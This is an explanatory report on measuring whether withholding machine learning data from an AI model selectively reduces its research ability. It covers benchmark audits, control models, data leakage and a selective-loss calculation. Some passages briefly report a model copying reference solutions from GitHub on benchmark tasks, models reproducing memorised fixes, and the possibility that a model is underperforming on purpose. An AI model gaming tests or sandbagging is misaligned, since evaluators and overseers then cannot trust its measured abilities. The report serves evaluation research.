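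The next tests cover ordinary software engineering. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for real projects such as database engines, compilers and authentication servers. A typical request is 148 words long, and the engineer's own solution changes 471 lines. The agent works offline and gets partial credit. Seven frontier models scored between 32.2% and 67.3%, so their scores have room to fall. The 100 tasks were those that were difficult for current frontier models, so a small experimental model would probably score close to zero. Short exercises, such as the 225 in Aider's polyglot benchmark, would suit it better.

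Rathi and Radford tested mathematics, science and unrelated knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One of these subjects is machine learning, so a tester has to move it to the target tests. Only their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, could answer enough of the questions to show a difference. Smaller models have to be tested by their prediction error on papers from each field instead. MMLU is too easy for frontier models, which answer nearly all of it correctly. The chemistry and photonics tasks in *PaperBenchX* are a more current test of their scientific reasoning, although these tasks also require programming. For unrelated knowledge, a tester can keep MMLU's non-science subjects and add harder questions on them.

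| Rung | Test | What a fall would probably mean |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical computing, statistics, GPU programming | GPU tasks in plain C; *StatABench* | The filter removed neighbouring material along with the machine learning |
| Ordinary software engineering | Change requests from Vrdoljak and colleagues | The filter removed ordinary code, or the withheld training tasks had also taught general programming habits |
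| Mathematics and science | MMLU's science subjects; *PaperBenchX* | The withheld data had helped the model to reason in general |
| Unrelated knowledge | MMLU's non-science subjects | The two models differ in something besides the withheld data, such as the amount of training |

If scores on unrelated knowledge clearly fall, the tester should find the cause before continuing the analysis. Removing machine learning papers should have little effect on a model's knowledge of law or history, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the experiment. The same fault would also have affected every other score, including those on the target tests.

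### What the audits of software benchmarks found

In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, probably the first software engineering tests a tester would consider, and withdrew its support for both. Their tasks come from real changes in the history of software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the change, and hidden tests check whether its solution works.

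OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not. For example, one problem could be solved only with a function named `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not specified in the description.

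It would be a mistake to conclude that 59.4% of the benchmark is faulty, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model often failed. The faulty ones number about

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82,

or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the problems that nobody audited. If no model could solve these 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that seemed to have almost 20 points left to gain may have had about three.

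OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted that advice after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which can't be compared directly with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified because it is a share of the whole benchmark. Some of the tests were also too lenient and passed incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this fault most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%.

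*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the benchmark, changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This is a count of edits, however, and 223 of those tasks needed changes only to their grading files. When engineers rewrote a task's instructions to correct a confirmed fault, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original instructions nor the reference solution, tried to solve the task from the new text. The new instructions were accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

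### How a bad test hides a real loss

Suppose that a filtered model solves 10 percentage points fewer of the sound tasks than the baseline model, but that 30% of the benchmark is broken. If both models fail the tasks with impossible tests and pass the ones with lenient tests, their scores on the broken tasks are the same. The measured fall is then

0.70 × 10 = 7 points.

A real loss of general ability has shrunk by almost a third, which makes the filter look more selective than it is.

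Memorised solutions can hide a loss in the same way. OpenAI probed three models from different developers and found that each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 wrote out the correct change to the login code of Django, a popular web framework. A machine learning filter should not remove Django code, so the filtered and baseline models could both have memorised this fix, and both would then pass even if the filtered model had become worse at programming. A tester should leave out the tasks that SWE-bench takes from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, because they have the opposite bias. The filter may remove their solutions, and the filtered model would then seem to have lost general programming skill when it only lacked some memorised answers.

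Even after its faulty tasks are removed, a benchmark can be too easy to reveal differences in ability. On the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, the best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 99.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%, a difference that a tester might dismiss as noise. But on the 51 tasks in the benchmark's Hard split, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 58.8%. The two scored about the same on the other 591 tasks, which were too easy to tell them apart. Dan and colleagues chose the hard tasks partly because several models had failed them, which may exaggerate the gap but is unlikely to account for all 31 points. If GPT-6 Astra had been the baseline and Gemini 3.8 Flash the filtered model, a tester who looked only at the full benchmark would have reported that coding ability held.

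Even on a good benchmark, "held" can only mean that the score did not fall by more than some stated amount. Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate that their choice of tasks makes scores uncertain by 3.3 to 5.5 points either way, and they warn against giving much weight to differences of less than about 5 points between neighbouring models. Running both models on the same tasks and comparing them task by task is more precise, but the tester still has to decide in advance how large a fall would matter and use enough tasks to detect it.

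### Matching the comparison tests to the target tests

The baseline model should score about the same on the comparison test and the research test before anyone compares how far scores fall. The same loss of ability takes fewer points off a score near 100% than off one near 50%. If the baseline model scores much higher on a coding test than on the research test, a general decline will therefore look specific to research, even if the coding test is sound.

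The target and comparison tests should also give the model the same tools, especially the same web access. Before Dan and colleagues closed the network, one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. If the target tests run offline and the comparison tests run online, copying can keep the coding score high while the research score falls. Both sets of tests should also use the same scaffold. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three different scaffolds. The choice of scaffold made little difference to two of the models, but the third, Inkling, scored between 84.1% and 91.6%.

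Length may be the hardest property to match, because many convenient reasoning tests consist of short questions while AI research tasks can last a working day. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what can go wrong. Two models have exactly the same knowledge, and either would complete any of the tasks if it kept going. The baseline model has a 95% chance of staying on the task through any given hour, and the filtered model has an 88% chance. Over eight hours, the chances of finishing are

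0.95⁸ ≈ 66% and 0.88⁸ ≈ 36%.

| Test | Baseline model | Filtered model | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute quiz question | 99.8% | 99.6% | about 0.3 |
| One-hour programming task | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| Eight-hour programming task | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Eight-hour research task | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The filtered model has lost no machine learning knowledge, but its score falls by 30 points on both the research task and the eight-hour programming task, while its score on the reasoning quiz hardly changes. A tester who compared only the research task with the quiz could mistake this for a selective loss of research ability. The equal drop on the programming task shows that the loss is not limited to research.

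Withholding could plausibly cause a loss of this kind. Machine learning tasks, such as tuning a training run over many hours, may be among the longest that a model practises in post-training. If so, a developer who removes them without adding other tasks of similar length also removes much of the model's practice at long tasks.

Testers can match tasks for length by how long they take people. HCAST, a suite from the AI agent testing organisation METR, has 189 tasks in machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning, with an estimate of human time for each. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the public tasks include building a simple web server and slightly changing images to fool an image classifier. They range from 1 to 450 minutes, so a tester can look for a programming task about as long as each machine learning task.

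These times can make a difficult task seem shorter than it is, because they come only from successful attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), professionals worked in the same environment as the AI agents, with bonuses for finishing and for speed, and 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded. The people who would have needed longest were probably the most likely to fail or give up. Matching tasks on the share of people who succeeded, as well as on the time they took, is therefore safer.

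The time a person needs for a task is also only a rough guide to how long a model will work on it. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra typically took 33 steps and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, though their scores were within four points of each other. A tester should record how many steps the baseline model takes on each test and pair tests with similar step counts.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable comparison for the longest research tasks. It has 20 software tasks, on which agents processed an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. Current agents solve fewer than 30% of them, so even a frontier baseline model might complete only five, which would make a drop in the filtered model's score hard to detect. Repeated attempts and credit for partial progress would help. Some of the tasks come from neighbouring technical fields, so the tester should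 also check that none involves machine learning.

Testers can check the logs to see whether persistence is the problem. A model that gives up leaves a short log with unfinished work, but many failures look different. In one set of Dan and colleagues' runs, the typical failed attempt contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much generated text as the typical successful one, because the agent had kept going without finding the answer. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated attempts that reached the limit on steps or output, including 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a test of withholding, that rule could remove the attempts on which the filtered model got lost, so it is better to count them as failures or grade whatever the agent had produced by then.

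### Whether lost GPU or data analysis skill counts as damage

If a filtered model writes slower GPU code than the baseline model, or chooses the wrong statistical test for an experiment, people who support withholding machine learning data can still disagree about whether the filter has failed.

On one view, it has, because people need both skills for work unrelated to AI, such as simulating fluid flow. Anthropic (2026) says its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 should leave the vast majority of AI development and research unaffected, which supports a narrow boundary that clearly excludes fluid simulation. Benchmark designers also separate data analysis from machine learning. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) puts benchmarks for exploring data in one group and those for machine learning engineering, including MLE-bench and RE-Bench, in another.

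On the other view, the loss is part of the intended effect. Faster GPU code makes training cheaper, and Anthropic's own suite of AI research tasks includes speeding up a GPU program. AI researchers also need to analyse experiments to learn much from them. A narrow boundary is easier to draw around requests than around training data. A classifier can sort requests by what the user wants the code for, but a model that learns to speed up a sparse matrix calculation can probably apply much of the same skill to a neural network. If GPU scores hold, the filter may have left an important part of research ability in place.

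The second view is stronger if the only purpose is to slow AI research. But the usual claim is that withholding data lowers research ability without lowering coding ability, and GPU programming is a form of coding. A developer who wants to exclude GPU programming should say so in the claim, and users should know that the model has that weakness.

Whichever view the tester takes, the choice has to come before the results. Suppose that the filtered model falls by 20 points on research tasks, 14 on GPU programming, and 2 on everything else. The filter did serious damage if GPU programming is a comparison test, but the loss is almost perfectly selective if it is a target test. A developer who chose afterwards could call it a target test if the score fell, or a comparison test showing that coding was unharmed if the score held. Because the developer could claim success either way, the GPU test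 would provide no evidence for the claim.

The tester can use the filter's instructions to decide whether a borderline test, such as GPU programming, is a target test or one on which scores should hold. If the developer instructed the classifier to remove all GPU code, they meant to lower that skill, and GPU programming belongs among the target tests. If they instructed it to keep GPU code for graphics and physics, a fall on those tasks is damage. Before running either model, the tester can write down which group each borderline test belongs to and how large a fall would count against the filter. Publishing the borderline scores separately lets readers who would group the tests differently work out the result for their own grouping.

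## Building the comparison models

To measure the effect of withholding the data, the tester has to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on it. No existing model is likely to meet that condition, so the developer has to train the baseline model for this comparison.

### What the baseline model has to share

The baseline model needs the same architecture (the arrangement of layers), number of weights, number of training tokens and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) as the filtered model. If a developer deletes the machine learning text and changes nothing else, the filtered model trains on fewer tokens and with less compute. It may then be slightly worse at everything, and a slight general decline can look large on long research tasks.

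The two models' post-training has to match because post-training alone can change scores a lot. In one of Rathi and Radford's experiments, practice on multiple-choice questions raised accuracy on new questions of the same kinds from 0.23 to 0.66. If the baseline model got more of this practice than the filtered one, the difference could easily be mistaken for the effect of the filter. Post-training can't be identical, since the filtered model must skip the machine learning tasks. The developer should replace them with an equal number of other tasks, similar in length and difficulty, so that both models get the same amount of practice on long tasks.

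The shared training data must also contain enough machine learning text for the baseline model to learn some of the subject. Rathi and Radford trained on an educational selection of web pages because, in early trials, even their largest models did poorly on medical questions after training on the ordinary selection. A small withholding experiment may similarly need data enriched with machine learning text. Its result would then apply less directly to a commercial model, whose data contains a smaller share of such text.

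### A control model and the replacement text

Machine learning papers and code are long, technical and fairly well written. If a developer replaces them with average web pages, the filtered model loses good technical text as well as machine learning content, and either loss could lower its research score. To separate the two effects, the developer trains a third model, the control, keeping the machine learning data but removing an equal amount of unrelated text of similar quality. The table shows the design with invented amounts, in billions of tokens.

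| Model | Shared text | Machine learning text | Unrelated technical text | Replacement text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 940 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Filtered | 940 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Control | 940 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 1,000 |

Suppose the baseline model scores 50% on research tasks and 70% on coding, the control 47% and 67%, and the filtered model 30% and 66%. The filtered model's research score is 20 points below the baseline's, but the control lost 3 points without losing any machine learning text, so about 17 points are due to the withheld data being about machine learning. The control also lost 3 points on coding, so about 3 of the 4 points that the filtered model lost there probably come from having a smaller amount of good technical text, and better replacement text might recover them.

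The unrelated text removed from the control's training data should contain the same kinds of documents as the withheld text, such as papers and code, in similar proportions. It should also come from a subject that none of the tests cover. Astronomy papers and code for processing telescope images might work, although the developer may have to combine several fields to get enough text. Removing ordinary web or database code would be a mistake because the control would lose skills that the coding tests measure.

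The best default replacement is new text drawn from the rest of the training mix in the same proportions. Repeating text the model has already seen would also keep the token count equal, but a model usually learns less from text the second time. A developer might prefer to add numerical code and statistics to protect the skills closest to machine learning. That could produce a better product, but any benefit from the added text would also hide damage done by the filter. To measure the effect of the filter alone, the developer would have to add the same text to the training data of all three models.

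Rathi and Radford tried two other ways of handling removed text. In one, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder token. In the other, called loss masking, they left the medical tokens in place but did not train the model to predict them. Both methods keep documents at their original length, so the filtered model processes as many tokens as the baseline but learns from fewer. Loss masking also lets the model read the unwanted text as context for the words that follow, and Rathi and Radford warn that the model may learn something about the subject that way. The placeholder is therefore the safer choice for a study that claims to have withheld the data.

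### How withheld material gets back in

If a filtered model still does well on research tests, it may have learned the ability from related subjects, or some machine learning data may have got past the filter. The developer can look for such data by checking each stage of training separately.

Some documents will get past any classifier. The best token classifier that Rathi and Radford built disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they added more errors at random, the filter's effect shrank sharply at first and then levelled off, so a very good classifier may work much better than a fairly good one. They also note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages.

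To estimate how much was missed, people can read a random sample of what the filter kept. Suppose that the original data contained 30 billion tokens of machine learning text out of 1,000 billion and the filter caught 95% of it. Then 1.5 billion tokens remain, about 0.15% of the kept text, and readers who check 10,000 random passages of equal length should find about 15 on machine learning. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that the share is below roughly

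3 / 10,000 = 0.03%,

which could still be about 290 million tokens. The developer can also run the classifier on a thousand machine learning papers that played no part in building it and count how many it would have kept. If it keeps too many, a stricter threshold will help, but Rathi and Radford found that removing more text also made their models worse in general.

Code repositories need a separate check, because a classifier trained on papers may not recognise machine learning in a program. A weather application can contain a training script, and a library's test files can include small neural networks. Searching for library names such as PyTorch and scikit-learn will find much of this code but will miss gradient descent written from scratch. The developer should therefore also compare how well the filtered and baseline models predict machine learning code written after their training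 data ended. If the filtered model does nearly as well, either machine learning code got through the filter or most of the test code is ordinary programming. Repeating the comparison on passages that only someone who knew machine learning could predict, such as the body of a training loop, would help distinguish these explanations.

Synthetic text is harder to inspect by source, because a model asked for worked statistics exercises may produce a lesson on training a classifier. The developer should therefore run the filter on the finished text, whatever its label, and record which model wrote each batch. It is more thorough to have a filtered model write the synthetic text, but no such model is available when the developer trains the first one in a series. In that case, the developer can train two small models, one with the synthetic text and one with ordinary text in its place, and see whether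 the first predicts machine learning papers better.

Post-training examples often include machine learning, because people ask chatbots about it and developers collect those conversations. The developer can start by running the classifier on the examples, and can also measure the filtered model's prediction error on new machine learning papers immediately before and after post-training. If the error falls on those papers but not on papers in other technical subjects, the examples probably taught the model some machine learning.

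Reinforcement learning tasks may be the easiest to overlook, because a task outside any machine learning collection can still require the model to train another model. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes designing new training optimizers as well as building a database server. One of Anthropic's biology tests, on predicting the properties of virus shells, measures both machine learning skill and knowledge of biology. Training tasks can be just as mixed as these tests. The developer should search the logs of the model's attempts for machine learning libraries, training loops and downloaded documentation, since a task description may not mention them. A more direct check is to post-train two copies of the filtered model, one with the suspect tasks and one with substitutes. If only the copy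 trained on the suspect tasks does well on AI research tests, those tasks restored the ability.

None of these searches will find text that improves an ability without mentioning the subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem in their own work, where the classifier looked for medical knowledge but the aim was to remove whatever improves medical ability. For machine learning, such text might include optimisation theory or the debugging of long simulations. The only way to find out whether a category of text has this effect is to remove it from a small model's data and see whether the research-related scores fall further.

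### Several sizes and repeated runs

Most people who ask about withholding want to know how it would affect a frontier model, but few developers would train one twice. If the developer instead trains filtered and baseline models at several smaller sizes, the tester can see whether the filter's effect grows or shrinks with size. Rathi and Radford did this with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering medical text became more effective as the models grew. They caution that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few samples the filter misses.

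Training a series of unfiltered baseline models with different amounts of compute also lets the tester express the lost ability as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs for the same score. Suppose that baselines trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have prediction errors of 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4 on machine learning papers. A filtered model trained with 100 units has an error of 2.7, the same as the 10-unit baseline, so its compute slowdown is 10. With only the 100-unit baseline, the tester would know that filtering raised the error by 0.3, but not how much training compute that difference is equivalent to.

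The smaller models add less to the cost than one might expect. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, and developers who want the best model for a given budget increase both together. A model half the size then needs about a quarter of the compute. Adding models at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the largest size costs

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 ≈ 0.33

of what the largest costs. For the small models, the tester has to rely on prediction error and short questions.

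Repeated training runs address a different uncertainty. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce models with somewhat different scores. Suppose that research scores vary between such runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one filtered and one baseline model then has a standard deviation of

3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points,

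and a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. With four runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 2.1 points, and the same gap is much harder to dismiss. Giving each model more attempts at the tests does not solve this problem, because it only measures the same two models more precisely.

Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large pretraining run. They can repeat small runs and use the spread in those results as a rough guide to the spread for the large one, or they can repeat only the post-training, as Rathi and Radford did with three random seeds when they trained their models to refuse medical questions. Repeating only the post-training is cheap, but it leaves out the variation from pretraining and so makes the result look more certain than it is.

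### Comparisons without a baseline model

An outside tester usually has only the released model and the developer's statement that it withheld the data. The tester can compare the model with an earlier version, with similar models from other developers, or with a prediction based on its general ability. The percentage scores Anthropic reports in the same system card show how much models' scores can differ for reasons that may have nothing to do with a data filter.

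| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 77.8 | 80.3 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | – | 88.0 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
| ArxivMath (mathematics) | 68.7 | 78.5 | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| BioMysteryBench, hard problems (biology) | 29.6 | 46.1 | 40 | – |

An earlier version from the same developer is often the closest available match, but progress between versions is uneven. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the score rose by 16.5 points on the hard biology problems and by 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro. If a filtered model gained only 2.5 points on research and 10 or more on other tests, the filter might be the reason, or that version might have improved least at research anyway. This comparison also cannot rule out the effects of a new architecture, more compute or different post-training. A large general improvement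 could hide a loss from filtering, since the research score could rise but by less than it would have with the data left in.

Using a similar model from another developer as the comparison avoids the problem of progress over time, but the two models differ in almost everything else. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are within a point of each other on Terminal-Bench and ArxivMath, yet GPT-5.5 scores 10.6 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. If a tester had chosen SWE-bench Pro as the target test and the other two as comparison tests, GPT-5.5 would seem to have a selective loss. The faults in SWE-bench Pro and differences in what the two companies trained their models to do may both contribute to the gap. The testing setup also matters. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench when the leaderboard's maintainer ran it, 83% when Anthropic repeated that configuration, and 83.4% with OpenAI's own scaffold. A comparison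 across developers can't rule out any of these explanations.

To predict a research score from general ability, the tester plots many models' research scores against a measure of their general ability and fits a line. The supposedly filtered model's distance below that line is one way to calculate selective loss. Using many models reduces the effect of any unusual one, and the scatter around the line shows how large a shortfall is ordinary. If the line predicts 50% and unfiltered models typically miss it by 8 points either way, a score of 40% is weak evidence of a filter. Even a shortfall of 25 points would not identify the cause. A developer that skipped research tasks in post-training because its customers never asked for them could produce the same result with every machine learning paper still in the data. The method also cannot rule out that the model is underperforming on purpose.

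These comparisons are more useful for challenging a developer's claim than for confirming it. If a model matches the best unfiltered models on new research problems, withholding data has not kept it from being useful for research, whatever the developer removed. A low score could have many causes. A regulator or customer with some influence should therefore ask the developer for a small model trained with the same filter as the large one, along with the small model's baseline.

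### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards

A tester without a baseline also can't get one by comparing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the restricted and unrestricted versions of a single commercial model. Fable 5 has a restriction on frontier model development, and only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes them as the same underlying model, so they share weights and were trained on the same machine learning data.

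The first version of the restriction was invisible to users and worked differently from the current one. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original wording, which said that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model on restricted requests. Instead, Anthropic would make its answers less effective by changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which alter the network's internal activity as it runs), or fine-tuning a small number of parameters. The company expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this version as a silent switch to a less capable model, which conflicts with the original wording.

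The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it was replacing the invisible safeguard with a visible fallback to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for first choosing an invisible one. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can target requests more narrowly. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The traffic estimate comes from the first version, and the revised system card omits it.

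Fable 5's benchmark scores could easily pass for a mild selective loss. On SWE-bench Pro, it scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. On Terminal-Bench, the scores were 84.3% and 88.0%, and in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Anthropic doesn't say which safeguards were involved, and those against cyberattacks may account for many of the cases. If the interrupted tasks were typical, and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as it does on the whole benchmark, Fable 5 should have scored about

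0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%.

Its actual score was lower, perhaps because Opus 4.8 is weaker on those tasks or because changing models partway through itself lowers performance.

On tests of AI research, the gap could be much larger. The estimate of 0.03% is no guide here, because it describes ordinary traffic and a research benchmark may consist largely of the requests that the safeguard looks for. Suppose that Mythos 5 solves 70% of a set of research tasks, Opus 4.8 solves 50%, and the safeguard flags 60% of the tasks from the start. If the flagged tasks are as hard as the rest, Fable 5 scores

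0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58%.

Anthropic's API blocks a flagged request unless the customer has set up a fallback. If the tester counts blocked tasks as failures, the score is 0.4 × 70 = 28%. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is therefore 12 points with a fallback and 42 without one. This gap reflects how often the safeguard is triggered and what happens when it is. It doesn't measure the effect of withholding data, because both models had the same training data.

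A safeguard can distort a real withholding experiment in the same way if it applies to only one of the models, or if it is triggered more often on one than on the other. The current version can at least be detected, since a blocked request returns a reason and the response shows when another model has answered. Early prototypes of the invisible version caused repeated reasoning failures in the deployed model, which someone reading the logs could have mistaken for missing knowledge. The tester needs access to both models with the safeguards switched off, because leaving out the flagged tasks would probably remove the ones that depend most on machine learning. To learn what withholding would do to a model like Mythos 5, Anthropic would have to train a second one without the machine learning data and test both without safeguards.

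## Calculating whether the loss is selective

A filtered model will rarely lose research ability and nothing else. Its coding and reasoning scores will often slip by a point or two as well, and a model that is slightly weaker in general also does slightly worse at research. The selective loss is the part of the fall in research scores that this general decline doesn't account for:

S = (R_baseline − R_filtered) − b(G_baseline − G_filtered)

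R is the score on the target tests and G is the score on the comparison tests. The factor b is the typical difference in R between unfiltered models whose G scores differ by one point. For example, b is 1.4 if unfiltered models that score one point lower on coding and reasoning typically score 1.4 points lower on research.

Take these invented scores, in percent.

| Test | Baseline model | Filtered model | Fall |
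|---|---|---|---|
| AI research (R) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Coding | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| Average of coding and reasoning (G) | 66 | 64.5 | 1.5 |

With b = 1, the selective loss is 20 − 1 × 1.5 = 18.5 points. With b = 1.4, it is 20 − 1.4 × 1.5 = 17.9 points. The choice of b hardly matters here because general ability fell so little. If another filter lowered R by 20 points but G by 14, S would be 6 points with b = 1 and 0.4 with b = 1.4. If the true value were 1.4, a tester who assumed b = 1 would mistake a general loss of ability for a selective one.

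### Estimating b

The best source for b is a series of unfiltered models of different sizes, trained on the same data as the baseline model. The tester runs both sets of tests on each model and fits a line through the scores. These scores are again invented.

| Training compute, relative to the baseline model | G | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 51 | 30 |
| 1/16 | 56 | 35 |
| 1/4 | 61 | 43 |
| 1 (the baseline model) | 66 | 50 |

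The best-fitting line rises by about 1.4 points of R for each point of G. On this line, an unfiltered model with the filtered model's G of 64.5 would have an R of about 47.9. The filtered model's R is 30, which is lower by the 17.9 points calculated above.

A developer who can't afford to train such a series can use checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) used them to test whether its models had lost one subject or had become worse in general. Its method confines a subject to one part of the network during training and then deletes that part. One model, which was meant to forget Spanish, ended up slightly worse at English than a model trained with 99% of the Spanish text filtered out, and about as good as that filtered model had been 80% of the way through training. But when the two models' checkpoints were matched on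 English, the first model was always worse at Spanish, so a general decline could not explain its weaker Spanish. Checkpoints of the baseline model can similarly show how R and G rise together, although the developer may have to post-train each one before it can attempt research tasks.

The models used to estimate b should share the baseline model's training data. For small models, the tester has to use prediction errors instead of scores. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that a shifted power law relates a model's error on one body of text to its error on another. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes once the tester has subtracted the lowest error that a model could reach on each text. According to the paper's subtitle, the training data determines the relationship, so models trained on other data could give the wrong b.

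Noise in G also distorts the estimate, and it does so in a predictable direction. If the true G scores of the unfiltered models have a standard deviation of 6 points, and measurement error adds a standard deviation of 3, the fitted slope shrinks on average by a factor of

6² / (6² + 3²) = 0.8.

A true b of 1.4 is then estimated as 1.12. For the filter that lowered G by 14 points, S would be 4.3 instead of 0.4. Underestimating b makes a filter that damages general ability look more selective than it is, so the comparison tests need enough tasks to estimate both b and G well.

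An outside tester with no such series can estimate b from many developers' models. Their published scores come from different benchmarks, so the tester first has to put them on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one at the research organisation Epoch AI from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit

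score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a larger α makes the score rise more steeply with capability. The tester would fit each benchmark's difficulty and α using unfiltered models only, then estimate the filtered model's capability from its comparison scores alone. The formula gives the research score that a typical model of that capability would get, and the selective loss is how far the filtered model falls below that score. Including the research scores when estimating capability would lower the estimate, so the calculated selective loss would be too small.

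The same formula shows where a value like 1.4 could come from. For small changes in capability, b in points is the ratio of the two slopes multiplied by the ratio of p(1 − p) on the two tests, where p is the score as a fraction. If the research test has 1.25 times the slope of the comparison tests, then at the baseline model's scores

b = 1.25 × (0.50 × 0.50) / (0.66 × 0.34) ≈ 1.4.

So b changes with the level of the scores, and a value estimated from much weaker models may be wrong for the baseline.

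The main drawback of Epoch's approach is its low precision. In cross-validation, Ho and colleagues' predicted scores had a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points (√0.0098 ≈ 0.10). A shortfall of 18 points is less than twice that typical error. Some of the error comes from specialisation, which a single capability number can't represent. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Models that share the baseline's training data and post-training should lie much closer to a common line, which is the main reason to prefer them.

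### When points and log-odds disagree

S can also use log-odds in place of percentage points, which corrects for the way a loss shrinks near 0% or 100%. In the running example, the falls are

- research: ln(0.50 / 0.50) − ln(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.85
- coding: ln(0.62 / 0.38) − ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.08
- reasoning: ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.69 / 0.31) ≈ 0.05

The average fall on the comparison tests is about 0.07, so S ≈ 0.85 − 0.07 = 0.78 with b = 1. The filtered model's odds of solving a research task are therefore e^(−0.78) ≈ 0.46 times what its general ability predicts. Calculated in percentage points, the predicted research score is about 48.4%, 18.4 points above the actual 30%. The two scales agree closely because all the scores are well away from 0% and 100%.

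Points and log-odds can give opposite results when one test is much easier than the other. Suppose the research score falls from 50% to 40% and the coding score from 95% to 90%. In points, with b = 1, S is 10 − 5 = 5, which suggests a selective loss. In log-odds, the research score falls by 0.41 and the coding score by 0.75, so S is −0.34, which suggests a larger loss in coding. This is mainly because the model now fails twice as many coding tasks, 10% instead of 5%.

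Most of this disagreement comes from assuming that b is 1 in points as well as in log-odds. If unfiltered models follow the log-odds relationship with b = 1, one that scores 90% on coding instead of 95% will score about 32% on research instead of 50%. In points, b is then about 18 / 5 = 3.6, and S is 10 − 18 = −8, which has the same sign as in log-odds. So the tester must estimate b separately on each scale, using models with scores close to those of the two being compared.

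Existing data do not show clearly which scale is better. Ho and colleagues also tried a model in which scores rise linearly with capability up to 100%, and it fitted about as well as their S-shaped curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864). The tester should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, but report S on both. If the sign of S depends on the scale, the best remedy is a harder comparison test.

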